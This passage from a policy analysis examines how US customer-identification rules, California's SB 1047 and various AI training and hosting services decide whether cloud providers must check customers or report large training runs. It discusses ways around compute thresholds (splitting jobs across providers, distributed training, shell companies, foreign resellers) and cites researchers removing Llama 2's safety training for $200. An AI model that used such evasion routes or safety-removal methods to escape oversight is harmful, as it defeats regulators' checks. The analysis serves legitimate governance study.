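OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent virtually all their computing power, account for about half of the total. The estimates are rough, especially for Google DeepMind, with a plausible range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Still, a duty that applied only when a provider served an outside customer would miss roughly half the computing power these five developers use.

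The half that it did reach would be highly relevant. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. But the share of frontier computing that developers rent could fall. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning more of their hardware, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026.

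Egan and Heim already considered developers with their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues say that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. One way to include such companies is to base the duty on owning a large cluster. The 2023 executive order required companies to report the location and capacity of any cluster that had fast enough networking and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second (roughly 100,000 H100s), whether or not they rented it out. This closes the gap in coverage but doesn't provide an independent check, because a developer that owns its chips is reporting on itself.

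Some companies both develop AI models and rent computing capacity to other developers. Willison (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which SpaceX says that it is training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity there and at the original Colossus to Anthropic. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Google also rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it. A provider has little reason to hide a rival's violations, which makes collusion less of a worry. But it may have a strong reason to study the rival's activities, so a law that requires providers to monitor their customers more closely should also limit what they can do with the information.

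### Gaining capability without training a new model

A customer must almost always run its own code to create a model. Some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model without running their own code, but those customers depend on the provider's model and methods. A bigger problem for the argument is that a customer may not need a new model.

Fine-tuning can change an existing model very cheaply. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip. Meta had published the weights, so nobody could stop them. A rule with a threshold near 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover a job this small, and a rule without a threshold would put everyone who rented one chip under suspicion. A compute rule can at best reach the original developer while the weights are still private. After that, safety depends on whether the developer publishes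 the weights and how well it protects them from theft.

Models can also become more capable through inference, since a model can often solve harder problems if it works for longer or makes many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that enough extra inference could make a model trained below a regulatory threshold as powerful as one trained above it. Returns tend to level off, so a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it. But the paper also reproduces results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, that show performance rising over a 10,000-fold increase in computing.

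Adding inference to the training total would be difficult, partly because nobody can know during training how much computing power users will later buy. The paper suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models further trained to make good use of heavy inference. This would extend the rules to more developers, but not to the customers who buy the inference.

Such a customer might download a model and run it on rented chips. The infrastructure provider would then have a record of the heavy use and could carry out checks if the law counted inference. If the customer instead paid the seller of a ready-made model for more answers, the infrastructure provider would know only the seller. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* considers looking for unusual amounts of inference, for example by someone using AI to find software vulnerabilities. Such misuse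 may not use enough computing to stand out from ordinary business. Even so, the growing value of inference weakens the case for exempting sellers of finished models, since they know who is buying it.

### Few providers, and jobs split between them

Large providers are still easy to identify because ownership remains concentrated and newer suppliers of frontier developers, such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, are well known. Identifying the relevant customers is harder. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommendation systems, biology and robotics, so providers need a threshold to avoid investigating thousands of customers who will never train a frontier model.

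Any published threshold encourages evasion. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller amounts. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. An AI developer could likewise buy computing power from several providers and stay below the threshold with each.

Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to split the next generation's training across more than ten providers to hide it, and few providers have that much capacity. The argument works well for the largest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which would have needed ten providers to keep each share below 10²⁶ FLOP. But a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need only four, so the protection is weakest for models just over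 the threshold.

Dividing the work is also becoming easier. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of chips each train their own copy of a model for many steps before averaging the changes, so they exchange much less data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* gives GPT-4.5 as an example of a model trained across many sites, although one company coordinated the work and had no reason to hide it.

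Providers could catch some jobs split between them by comparing customer lists, but competitors that share such information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim want the US government to publish guidance on what is allowed. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. This works only if both companies have identified the customer correctly, which is difficult when the buyer uses shell companies.

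A customer could also go to a provider in another country. Egan and Heim think a US scheme would have wide reach at first, because US companies own most of the world's large data centres, but that customers would eventually leave if the US acted alone. They propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues consider making access to advanced chips conditional on joining such a body, and warn that this could hurt the US chip industry.

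### What follows for finished models

Regulators of large training runs have good reason to start with infrastructure providers. A customer that can only send prompts to a chatbot cannot train a model on the provider's chips, however much it spends, so their rules can exclude software services without missing any of those runs. Excluding these services also spares many companies unnecessary paperwork.

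The argument for regulating infrastructure providers does not justify leaving finished models unregulated, because people can also do harm with a model that someone else has trained. Sastry and colleagues expect any system of frontier AI regulation to include rules on deployment. They doubt that those rules would be enough alone, largely because copies of a model can run where no regulator can find them. A model that stays on its developer's servers is not hidden in that way, and the developer can refuse to serve an account.

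Checks on infrastructure customers also do little to identify the users of finished models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services. Epoch AI estimates that these services used about 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. A rule that covered only infrastructure would require Amazon to identify a customer that rented a large cluster, but not one that used the same number of chip-hours by buying answers from Claude. Treating the two differently can be justified only by what the second customer could do with the answers.

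## How US customer-identification rules define an infrastructure service

The most detailed US attempt to separate infrastructure from finished software in law began as a response to hacking rather than AI. According to Trump's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving on before investigators could get records through the courts. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers of US infrastructure services to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

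President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty to report when a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to customers of foreign resellers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security combined this order and the 2021 one in a single proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which repeats the 2021 definition of an infrastructure product almost word for word. A definition written to address hackers' use of rented servers would therefore determine which companies had to report AI training.

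### The definition clause by clause

Under the 2021 order, an IaaS product must provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources". Any one of these is enough, so a company that rents out only storage would meet this requirement. The requirement excludes very little, since almost any online service supplies some processing. BIS gives domain name registration as one example of a service that fails it. The registrar records that a name belongs to the customer and supplies no computing.

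The customer must also be able to "deploy and run software that is not predefined", which excludes SaaS. Someone using web-based email or sending prompts to a ready-made model chooses what goes into the provider's program but cannot replace it with another. NIST's definition of IaaS uses the phrase "arbitrary software", which suggests that the customer can run anything. "Not predefined" is easier to satisfy. A managed training service that accepts only certain programming languages still meets this requirement, because the customer writes the code.

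Whether the order's definition covers PaaS depends on how one reads "including" in the phrase "including operating systems and applications". If a customer must be able to install both, PaaS is outside the definition, because the provider chooses the operating system. If the phrase only gives examples of software, PaaS is inside. The next sentence of the definition favours the narrower reading, since it describes a customer who "has control over the operating systems, storage, and any deployed applications". But that sentence begins with what the customer "typically" does not control, and if "typically" applies to the whole sentence, it describes the usual product rather than setting a condition.

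The definition covers both "managed" and "unmanaged" services. In a managed service, the provider handles "some aspects of system configuration or maintenance", such as installing security updates on a rented server that the customer administers. A PaaS provider handles nearly all of the configuration, so it could argue that its service goes well beyond "some aspects". BIS could answer that the order sets no upper limit. The reference to managed services is probably the part of the definition most likely to cover a managed training service.

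The order also lists virtual machines and "dedicated" machines, such as bare-metal servers. Large AI training jobs mostly run on dedicated hardware under long contracts, which may not meet NIST's criteria for cloud computing. The order does not require self-service, pooling or quick scaling, so a three-year lease of 50,000 servers and a virtual machine rented by the hour both count as infrastructure.

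Finally, the definition covers "complimentary or 'trial' offerings". Hackers can open a free account, use it for an attack and abandon it, so excluding free accounts would have defeated the purpose of the rules. The definition has no minimum size, so a student with one free virtual machine is an infrastructure customer on the same terms as a company renting 1,000 AI chips. Egan and Heim would have started checks only at the level of computing power used for a leading model.

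### A wider reading in the preamble

In an early analysis, *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud Software and Remote Computing Services*, the law firm Wiley called the definition "potentially sweeping" and thought it might cover network management platforms and even some social media applications, depending on how the department wrote its rules.

BIS chose a wide reading. Its preamble, the explanatory part of the proposal, welcomes an "expansive definition" and says that it includes every service in which the customer does not control the underlying hardware but contracts with someone else for access to it. The preamble gives three examples:

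- content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website's files close to its visitors
- proxy services, which relay a customer's internet traffic
- domain name resolution, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a server

Customers of a basic proxy or name-resolution service do not run their own software on it. To include these services, BIS has to disregard the requirement that customers can run software that is "not predefined", and without that requirement it is hard to see what excludes SaaS. An email provider could argue that its customers contract for a mailbox, not for access to hardware, but a company selling heavy use of an AI model could rely on that argument with less confidence. In a dispute, the text of the regulation would normally carry more weight than the preamble, but a provider deciding whether to comply would still have to take the enforcing agency's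 interpretation seriously.

The proposal defines a provider as any "United States person" that offers an infrastructure product, including US resellers. It excludes foreign subsidiaries of US providers, as several companies and groups had requested. A US cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore would not have to check customers' identities as a provider, although it might count as a foreign reseller if it sold its parent's capacity.

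### Identity checks and foreign resellers

Every provider would need a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number. A corporate customer would also give its place of incorporation and name its beneficial owners, defined much as in Egan and Heim's scheme. The provider would log the IP addresses used to access the account. Trump's order had also included national identification numbers, but the department dropped them as unduly burdensome.

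The provider would then verify the information, using documents or other methods, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify its programme to the department every year. Customers with only US owners would be exempt from verification, but the provider would have to ask every customer for information to find out who was exempt.

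A provider could be exempt from most of these requirements if it ran an approved "abuse deterrence" programme, which detects and responds to warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. The provider would still have to file any required reports on AI training. The department could also order providers to refuse or restrict accounts from a particular country or person linked to cyberattacks.

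BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure counts a core group of infrastructure providers, and the higher one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, though BIS concedes that most of them probably resell no infrastructure. BIS also assumed that each firm would open 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year and spend about 20 minutes, or $39, checking each. That number of accounts looks far too low for a global provider with free trials. A provider that opened a million foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million checking them.

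Resellers are a weak point in any identity check, because a customer can buy from one abroad that keeps no records. Under the proposal, a US provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran equivalent identification programmes. It would certify those programmes to the department each year and hand over a reseller's written programme within ten days of a request. If a reseller did not fix its failings, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The US government would in effect use American providers to enforce its rules on companies it cannot easily reach. The reseller rules are also the part of the scheme most likely to uncover an AI developer that rents its chips through an intermediary.

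### Reports on large training runs

Unlike the identity checks, the duty to report AI training depends on the model involved. The definition of an infrastructure product determines only which companies must report. A provider would have to tell the department about any transaction with or for a foreign person that might lead to the training of a "large AI model" whose capabilities could help with cyberattacks. Training means any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so it includes fine-tuning.

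The proposal gives no number for "large". BIS planned to publish technical conditions later, and Executive Order 14110 had set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations until then. The condition about cyberattacks would probably exclude few models, since writing phishing messages and finding software flaws both count. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the definition could capture all sufficiently large models.

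The provider would have 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also have to describe the customer's cybersecurity practices and any unauthorised access to model weights in the previous four years.

The duty applies when a provider has "knowledge" of a transaction, which includes being aware that one is highly probable. BIS would infer this awareness if a provider deliberately avoided learning the facts. A company that had billed a foreign customer for well over 10²⁶ operations could hardly claim ignorance on the grounds that its contract barred it from reading the customer's code.

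BIS gives four examples of the reporting duty. In one, a foreign company signs a contract to train its model on a US provider's infrastructure. In another, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, as large cloud companies have done with AI developers. In the other two, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client. In one of these, the machines are in a third company's data centre, and only the company doing the training has to report, not the data centre's owner.

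A client that has someone else train its model may never run any software itself, so it might not be buying infrastructure under the "not predefined" test. BIS still treats the transaction as reportable, so a provider that rents out machines and also sells hosted training would have to report large jobs of either kind. It is less clear whether a company that sells only hosted training would have to report, because the duty applies to "each U.S. IaaS provider", while the company doing the training is described in the rule's examples only as "a U.S. person".

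### Arguments over the scope

The department had already asked for views on the definition in 2021 and received 21 comments. It reported that many respondents wanted the broadest possible definition, to catch as much foreign hacking as they could. Others wanted a narrow one that excluded companies selling platforms and software but no infrastructure. Many also wanted investigators to have better access to the records of companies that register domain names. The department left domain registration out of the definition because registration provides no computing resource.

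Most of the objections in 2024 came from industry. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, wrote that the proposal had "a number of fatal flaws" and would harm a wide range of internet companies, users' privacy and ultimately national security. Many of its members sell the kinds of service the preamble had added. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but considered the proposed methods ineffective.

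The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred abuse-deterrence programmes to identity checks, arguing that good security practice would be more effective. It also asked the department to write separate rules for the two executive orders. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* recounts that others wanted the department to narrow the range of products and providers or drop the disclosure requirements altogether. Some warned that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks. BSA suggested requiring reports only above a very large amount of computing power, which would have narrowed the rule without changing its service categories.

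The main problem with the scope, as the Chamber's request to split the rules suggests, is that BIS used one definition both for tracing attacks and for AI training. A hacker can use a proxy to hide where an attack comes from without running any software on it, and small and free accounts are useful to hackers too. There is therefore a reasonable case for a wide definition with no minimum size if the purpose is to trace attacks. But a proxy is useless for training a large AI model, and a free trial is far too small, so a rule about training could cover only a handful of services above a high threshold. The single definition gave companies that had nothing to do with AI training a reason to oppose the whole proposal.

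### Status in December 2026

Trump's order gave the department 180 days to propose regulations, but the department took three years. It does not appear to have issued a final rule or withdrawn the proposal by early December 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not yet enacted. VoveID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 article on an identity-verification company's blog, also describes the final rule as pending. US providers therefore have no duties under the proposed rule.

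The legal basis for the proposal has also narrowed. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the instruction to require reports on AI training and the explicit instruction to extend identity checks to foreign resellers' customers. His own 2021 order remains, and a presidential message to the Congress that convened in January 2025, printed as *House Document 119-13*, lists it among the orders on the continuing national emergency over cyberattacks.

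The department could therefore still finalise identity checks for foreign customers of US infrastructure. These checks have the firmest legal basis of anything in the proposal, but the least to do with AI. The department might also be able to keep some of the reseller duties, because the 2021 order mentions sub-lessees and resale accounts. Requiring reports on AI training would probably take a new order or a statute, since the 2021 order doesn't mention AI models. BIS has meanwhile turned to export licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies.

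### California's definition by capacity

California's legislature tried a definition that ignores service categories. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, mainly concerned developers of the largest AI models, but one section placed duties on anyone who "operates a computing cluster". A cluster had to meet three conditions:

- data-centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connects its machines
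- its theoretical maximum speed is at least 10²⁰ operations per second
- its operator or customers can use it to train AI

Connections between machines can be "transitive". If machine A is linked to B, and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster even though A and C have no direct link.

The speed threshold is the same as the one for clusters in the 2023 executive order, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. At 34% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in 34 days. The bill does not specify the numerical precision of an "operation". An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips might be enough to meet the threshold if 8-bit operations count.

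An operator's duties would begin when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which the bill defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would also create one. The operator would have to:

- identify the customer and record its means of payment and business purpose
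- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat the checks each time if the customer came back for that much computing power
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly whatever the customer was using to train or run models

The penalty for a first violation was at most $50,000, which is 0.05% of the cost of the cheapest qualifying model trained from scratch. Violations of the federal proposal could bring civil or criminal penalties under the law on national emergencies.

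The table compares the two approaches on six cases. It assumes that the federal proposal had taken effect with the 10²⁶ stopgap, and that each job on rented chips runs for 90 days at 34% utilisation.

| Customer | Federal proposal of 2024 | SB 1047's cluster section |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign individual with a free virtual machine | Identity check | Nothing |
| Foreign company renting 1,000 H100s | Identity check | Nothing |
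| Foreign company renting 100,000 H100s | Identity check and training report | Identity and purpose check |
| US-owned company renting 100,000 H100s | Only enough information to establish that it is US-owned | Identity and purpose check |
| Developer using its own chips | Nothing | Nothing, but separate duties as a developer |
| Buyer of answers from a ready-made model | Probably nothing | Unclear if the volume is enormous |

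The federal definition covers small jobs and free accounts, as well as products sold through a chain of resellers. It could lead investigators to someone who rents a few chips to run a stolen model. Its greatest gap for AI is that a US-owned company could train the world's most powerful model on rented chips without any report from its provider, and most of the leading developers are American.

SB 1047 does not distinguish between foreign and domestic customers. It also applies whether the operator calls its product infrastructure, a platform or something else, so a provider could not avoid the rules by managing the customer's operating system. The trigger is an amount of computing power that *would be* sufficient for training, even if the customer cannot train anything with it. The bill might therefore cover customers who only use finished models. For example, a company that bought 100 billion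 long answers from a trillion-weight model would use about 10²⁶ operations. The bill does not say whether buying answers counts as "utilizing compute resources."

The bill's thresholds also leave gaps. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, measured at 16-bit precision, is half the required size, but it could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 68 days. A developer could also spread the work over several smaller clusters with slower connections between them. The cost condition would weaken over time. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations on H100s cost around $160 million, so a model of that size would no longer meet the definition if the price fell by about 40%. The bill let a state agency revise the number of operations from 2027, but the dollar figure could change only with inflation.

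In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) questioned whether regulation should be based on the cost and number of computations rather than a system's actual risks. He objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. That is a fair objection to using size to decide which models are dangerous. It applies less to the bill's section on computing clusters, which used size only to determine when an operator had to ask who its customer was and what the computing power was for. The veto blocked that section along with the rest of the bill, and California left it out of the frontier AI law it passed a year later. As summarised in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, that law places duties on large developers but none on the companies that rent them chips.

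## Platform services that fall between the categories

California's bill would have applied to a large cluster regardless of what its operator called the product. Under the federal proposal, coverage depends on whether a product is infrastructure, which is unclear for many AI services. The table compares six kinds of service by how much control they give the customer and what the provider can see. Its entries describe typical products, but individual products vary and providers change them often.

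| Service | Customer's code on the provider's machines | Change weights | Take weights away | Computing power for one job | What the provider sees besides billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Thousands of chips | Hardware health, often job logs |
| Training API | Little or none | Yes, through the API's commands | Usually, if the original model is open | As much as the provider allots | Training text, weights, number of steps |
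| Hosted fine-tuning | None, or a scoring function | Only by the provider's method | Rarely, unless the original model is open | As much as the provider allots | Training examples, resulting weights |
| Serverless GPU function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually one server per call | Run times, type of chip |
| Endpoint for the customer's weights | Usually none | No | The customer already has them | Many chips, but only for inference | The weights, and often prompts and outputs |
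| Agent with a sandbox | Yes | Only for very small models | Yes, for those models | A few processor cores | Prompts, and usually the code |

### Managed training

Amazon's SageMaker HyperPod and the custom training service on Google's Vertex AI both let customers train large models on rented chips. HyperPod gives the customer a standing cluster. Amazon supplies the initial software, monitors the hardware, replaces servers that fail and can restart a training job from the last saved copy of the weights. The customer's engineers can still log in to the servers as administrators and install what they like. On Vertex AI, the customer packages its training program, with everything the program needs to run, in a container and specifies how many machines and chips it wants. Google starts the machines, runs the container and shuts the machines down when the job ends.

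By NIST's definitions, HyperPod is close to IaaS and custom training on Vertex AI is PaaS. HyperPod also fits the federal proposal's description of a "managed" infrastructure product, because Amazon and the customer share the maintenance. The difference in category matters little for training, because a container can hold almost any training program, both services are built for jobs on very large numbers of chips, and the finished weights end up in storage that the customer controls. A developer could probably move from HyperPod to Vertex AI with modest changes to its code, and so escape a rule that covers only customers who administer their own operating system.

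Google may know more about a customer's job than Amazon does. Each Vertex AI job goes through Google's scheduler with a stated size, start and end. A HyperPod customer can run several jobs on its cluster, and Amazon then has to infer when one stops and the next begins.

### Tinker, a training API

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded in 2025 by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, sells a service called Tinker that is harder to classify. Customers write a training program and run it on their own computers, which need no AI chips. The program sends commands to Thinking Machines, which carries them out on its GPUs (the most common kind of AI chip). The company promises customers "full control over the training loop and all the algorithmic details" on its introductory page, *Tinker*.

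Suppose a company wants a model that writes correct queries for its own database. An engineer chooses an existing model by typing its name into the program, which then repeats a cycle:

1. The command `sample` makes the current model write text. The program might ask for 16 attempts at each of 100 questions.
2. The engineer's program runs the attempts on the company's database and scores them. This happens on the company's computer, so Thinking Machines never needs access to the database.
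3. The program sends the attempts and scores back with `forward_backward`. Tinker runs the text through the model and calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each trainable weight to make the better attempts more likely.
4. The command `optim_step` makes the change. The engineer sets its size, called the learning rate.

After perhaps a few hundred cycles, `save_state` stores the result. The engineer has decided what the model was trained on, what counted as a good answer, how fast the weights changed and when to stop, without choosing a chip, logging in to a server or uploading a program.

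Step 3 depends on a loss function, the formula that turns the model's output into a single measure of error. Customers normally pick one by name from what Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* calls "a predetermined set of options". They can also write their own. As Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains, Tinker does not send the customer's function to the server and splits the calculation instead:

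- The server runs the text through the model and returns ℓᵢ, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each target word.
- The customer's computer works out the loss L from those numbers, along with gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ, which measures how much the loss would change if ℓᵢ changed slightly.
- The server receives the gᵢ, treats them as constants, and calculates the gradient of the sum Σ gᵢℓᵢ with respect to the weights θ.

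By the chain rule, ∂L/∂θ = Σ gᵢ(∂ℓᵢ/∂θ), which is exactly the gradient of that sum. The provider's chips therefore make the update that the customer's private formula requires while running only the provider's program. This takes 1.5 times as many operations as using a built-in loss function and up to three times as long.

On a literal reading, Tinker fails the federal proposal's "not predefined" test and so is not infrastructure, because the only software the customer chooses runs on the customer's own computer. But Thinking Machines Lab's *ServiceClient* describes an early version of a feature that uploads the customer's loss function and, where possible, runs it on the server. The function can use only mathematical operations, and its steps cannot vary with the numbers it receives. Because it is still the customer's code running on the provider's machine, a lawyer could argue that this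 feature turned Tinker into infrastructure, although it saves customers time without giving them more control over the model.

#### How far a Tinker customer can go

Tinker's more important limit is that it offers only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A model stores its weights in large grids, and a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million. For a grid of that size, LoRA at Tinker's default setting would add two thin grids, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, and train only those. Together they hold 262,000 weights, under 2% as many as the original. A customer can change an existing model's behaviour a good deal this way but cannot build a new model from scratch.

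A training API doesn't need to have that limit. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* describes training-server software with very similar commands that can train all of a model's weights. If a provider hosted such software and let customers start with an untrained model, customers could train it from scratch without running any code on the provider's machines. Other companies already sell services like Tinker. Fireworks AI's *Custom train step* describes the same arrangement for private loss functions, and Baseten has a command for downloading the trained weights.

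Price also makes it unlikely that anyone will reach the usual reporting thresholds through Tinker, which charges by the token (a word or part of a word) rather than by the machine. The largest model in Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* is Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 2.8 trillion weights, uses 104 billion of them for each token, and costs $32 per million tokens to train. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would cost $3,200. By the rule of six operations per active weight for each token, that would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 1,000 H100s at full speed could do in about a minute. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take 160 trillion tokens and cost about $5 billion, compared with around $160 million for the same number of operations on rented H100s.

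A small job can still matter. Researchers removed Llama 2 Chat's safety training for $200. Tinker's list also includes "base" models, which have not been trained to chat or follow instructions. The customer does that training and so decides what, if anything, the model will refuse to do.

#### What Thinking Machines can see

Thinking Machines handles the training text, holds the weights and counts every token. It can calculate the operations in a job from the token count and model size, whereas a company renting out servers has to estimate how busy its chips were. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) gives the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use and content, by automated or manual review, but bars it from training its own models on that content. A law could require this monitoring without any change to the technology.

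When a customer runs a private loss function on their own computer, the server receives the target words and their numerical weightings but none of the other data the function uses, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient*. Thinking Machines may therefore see what a model is learning to write but not why the customer prefers it.

Thinking Machines also loses control of model weights once a customer downloads them. Its terms let customers download open models and their own modifications of them, but not the company's own models unless it agrees in writing. A customer can have the exported files encrypted so that only its own key opens them. A customer can also let another account load its saved weights and continue the training run exactly where it stopped. Several accounts could therefore share one long run, so a limit on each account's computing power would not cap the run's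 total. The company could probably trace such a run because the saved copies are on its own service, but it would have to check for one.

Identifying the people behind those accounts is also difficult because Thinking Machines runs some or all of its services on other companies' machines. The owner of those machines deals with Thinking Machines as its customer and may know nothing about the people using Tinker. Under the federal proposal, a US company that resells infrastructure would have to check the identity of its foreign customers. If Tinker is not infrastructure, however, Thinking Machines is not a reseller, and neither company would have to identify Tinker's foreign users. The terms of service require customers to confirm that they are not on US restricted-party lists and are not at least 50% owned by anyone who is, but this confirmation does not verify their identity.

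### Hosted fine-tuning

In ordinary hosted fine-tuning, the customer doesn't control the individual training steps. If the original model is closed, the provider normally keeps the fine-tuned model and can test it before anyone uses it. Hosted fine-tuning is the easiest training service to justify excluding from an infrastructure rule, provided that someone is required to do that testing.

Reinforcement fine-tuning gives the customer more influence. One example is Serverless RL, from Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. The customer defines success through a reward function but doesn't have to write the training loop. At each step, the service collects records of what the customer's AI agent did, along with its reward scores, according to Weights & Biases' *Usage information and limits*. It then uses this data to update a LoRA addition to a base model, on GPU clusters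 it manages. A company that wanted a model good at breaking into computers could reward it for every successful break-in, without supplying examples of how to do it.

A reward function is a program that may run on the customer's machines or the provider's. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, introduced in 2025, ran customers' Python scoring programs on OpenAI's servers, in a closed environment without internet access. Yet those customers had less control over training than a Tinker customer whose code runs only on a laptop. A test based on whether the customer's code runs on the provider's machines would therefore wrongly cover OpenAI's service instead of Tinker.

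European law instead sets a test for when someone who changes a model takes on the duties of the company that made it.

### Serverless GPU functions

With a serverless GPU service, such as Modal or Beam, the customer uploads code and the provider runs it on a GPU only when something calls it. The provider finds a free GPU, starts the code, bills by the second and then gives the GPU to another customer. The customer never manages the server. NIST would probably call this PaaS. The service easily passes the "not predefined" test because the customer's code can be almost anything, including a training program.

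A single call usually gets at most the eight GPUs in one server, often with a time limit. Eight H100s at 34% utilisation perform about 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations a day. At that rate, fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 100 million words would take under three days, if the model fitted on the server, while 10²⁶ operations would take more than 1,000 years. A customer could start thousands of calls at once and try to combine them with a method such as DiLoCo, which needs little communication between groups of chips. The provider would notice, because its systems would have to allocate thousands of free GPUs to one account.

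These services compete with training APIs for small jobs. Beam calculates in *Tinker model pricing* that fine-tuning a model of eight billion weights on 50 million tokens costs $20 on Tinker and about $4.55 on an A100 (an older Nvidia chip) rented from Beam. Beam has a commercial interest in that comparison, which leaves out the engineer's time, but a customer can get much the same model from either service. If only services that run the customer's code, like Beam, had to check identities, a customer who objected could do this job on Tinker for about $15 more.

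### Endpoints for a customer's own weights

An endpoint is an address to which software sends requests for a model's answers. Some providers will host an endpoint for weights that the customer uploads. The provider loads the weights into its own software and keeps it running. Thinking Machines' terms, for example, allow customers to host their own proprietary models on its services.

Whether running a customer's uploaded model counts as infrastructure depends on whether weights are software. The provider owns the program that reads the weights and uses the same one for every customer who uploads a model of that design, so the weights could be data, like a document opened in an online word processor. But the weights determine nearly everything the model does. If they are data, a customer could run a stolen or deliberately dangerous model on hundreds of chips without being an infrastructure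 customer. If they are software, so is a small LoRA file from a fine-tuning service, and most hosted fine-tuning becomes infrastructure as soon as the customer uses the result.

No one can train a large model through such an endpoint, so a rule about training has little reason to cover it, but a rule about the use of dangerous models has a strong reason to. The provider is unusually well placed to help because it holds the weights in a form that its own software can read. It could compare the weights with those of known models, or send the model test questions before letting the customer use it. Unlike a company that rents out machines, it can usually know which model is running, so it could block a particular one. A customer that disliked this could rent a virtual machine and run the weights there, though this would take some setup work.

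### Agents with a sandbox

Many AI assistants can now run programs as well as write them. The provider gives the assistant a sandbox, a small virtual machine cut off from the provider's other systems, and the assistant uses it to analyse a spreadsheet, test code or draw a chart. Users can generally ask the assistant to run their own programs too.

An AI assistant that can run users' code might count as an infrastructure product under the proposal, although it is sold as finished software and most of its users think of it that way. It supplies processing and storage, and a user who pastes in a program for it to run has deployed and run software that is "not predefined". The provider could object, as a PaaS provider would, that users can't install their own operating system, but the proposal may mention operating systems only as an example. The proposal also covers free offerings, so a free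 chatbot with a sandbox might be included.

A typical sandbox can do very little computing because it has only a few ordinary processor cores and no AI chip. One core can perform about 10¹¹ operations per second, so a sandbox with four would need around eight million years to perform 10²⁶. A million sandboxes working together perfectly would still need eight years, and many have no internet access through which to work together. A user could train a toy model in one, like those students build for homework. If a provider added a powerful GPU, the sandbox would become a serverless GPU function with a chatbot attached, and a rule could treat it as one.

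An agent with internet access could use its owner's account to rent a cluster from another company. That company would be supplying the computing power, so an infrastructure rule would apply to it as usual. Internet access also strengthens the case for covering sandboxes in a rule against hacking, but not in a rule about AI training.

### Three ways to classify a mixed product

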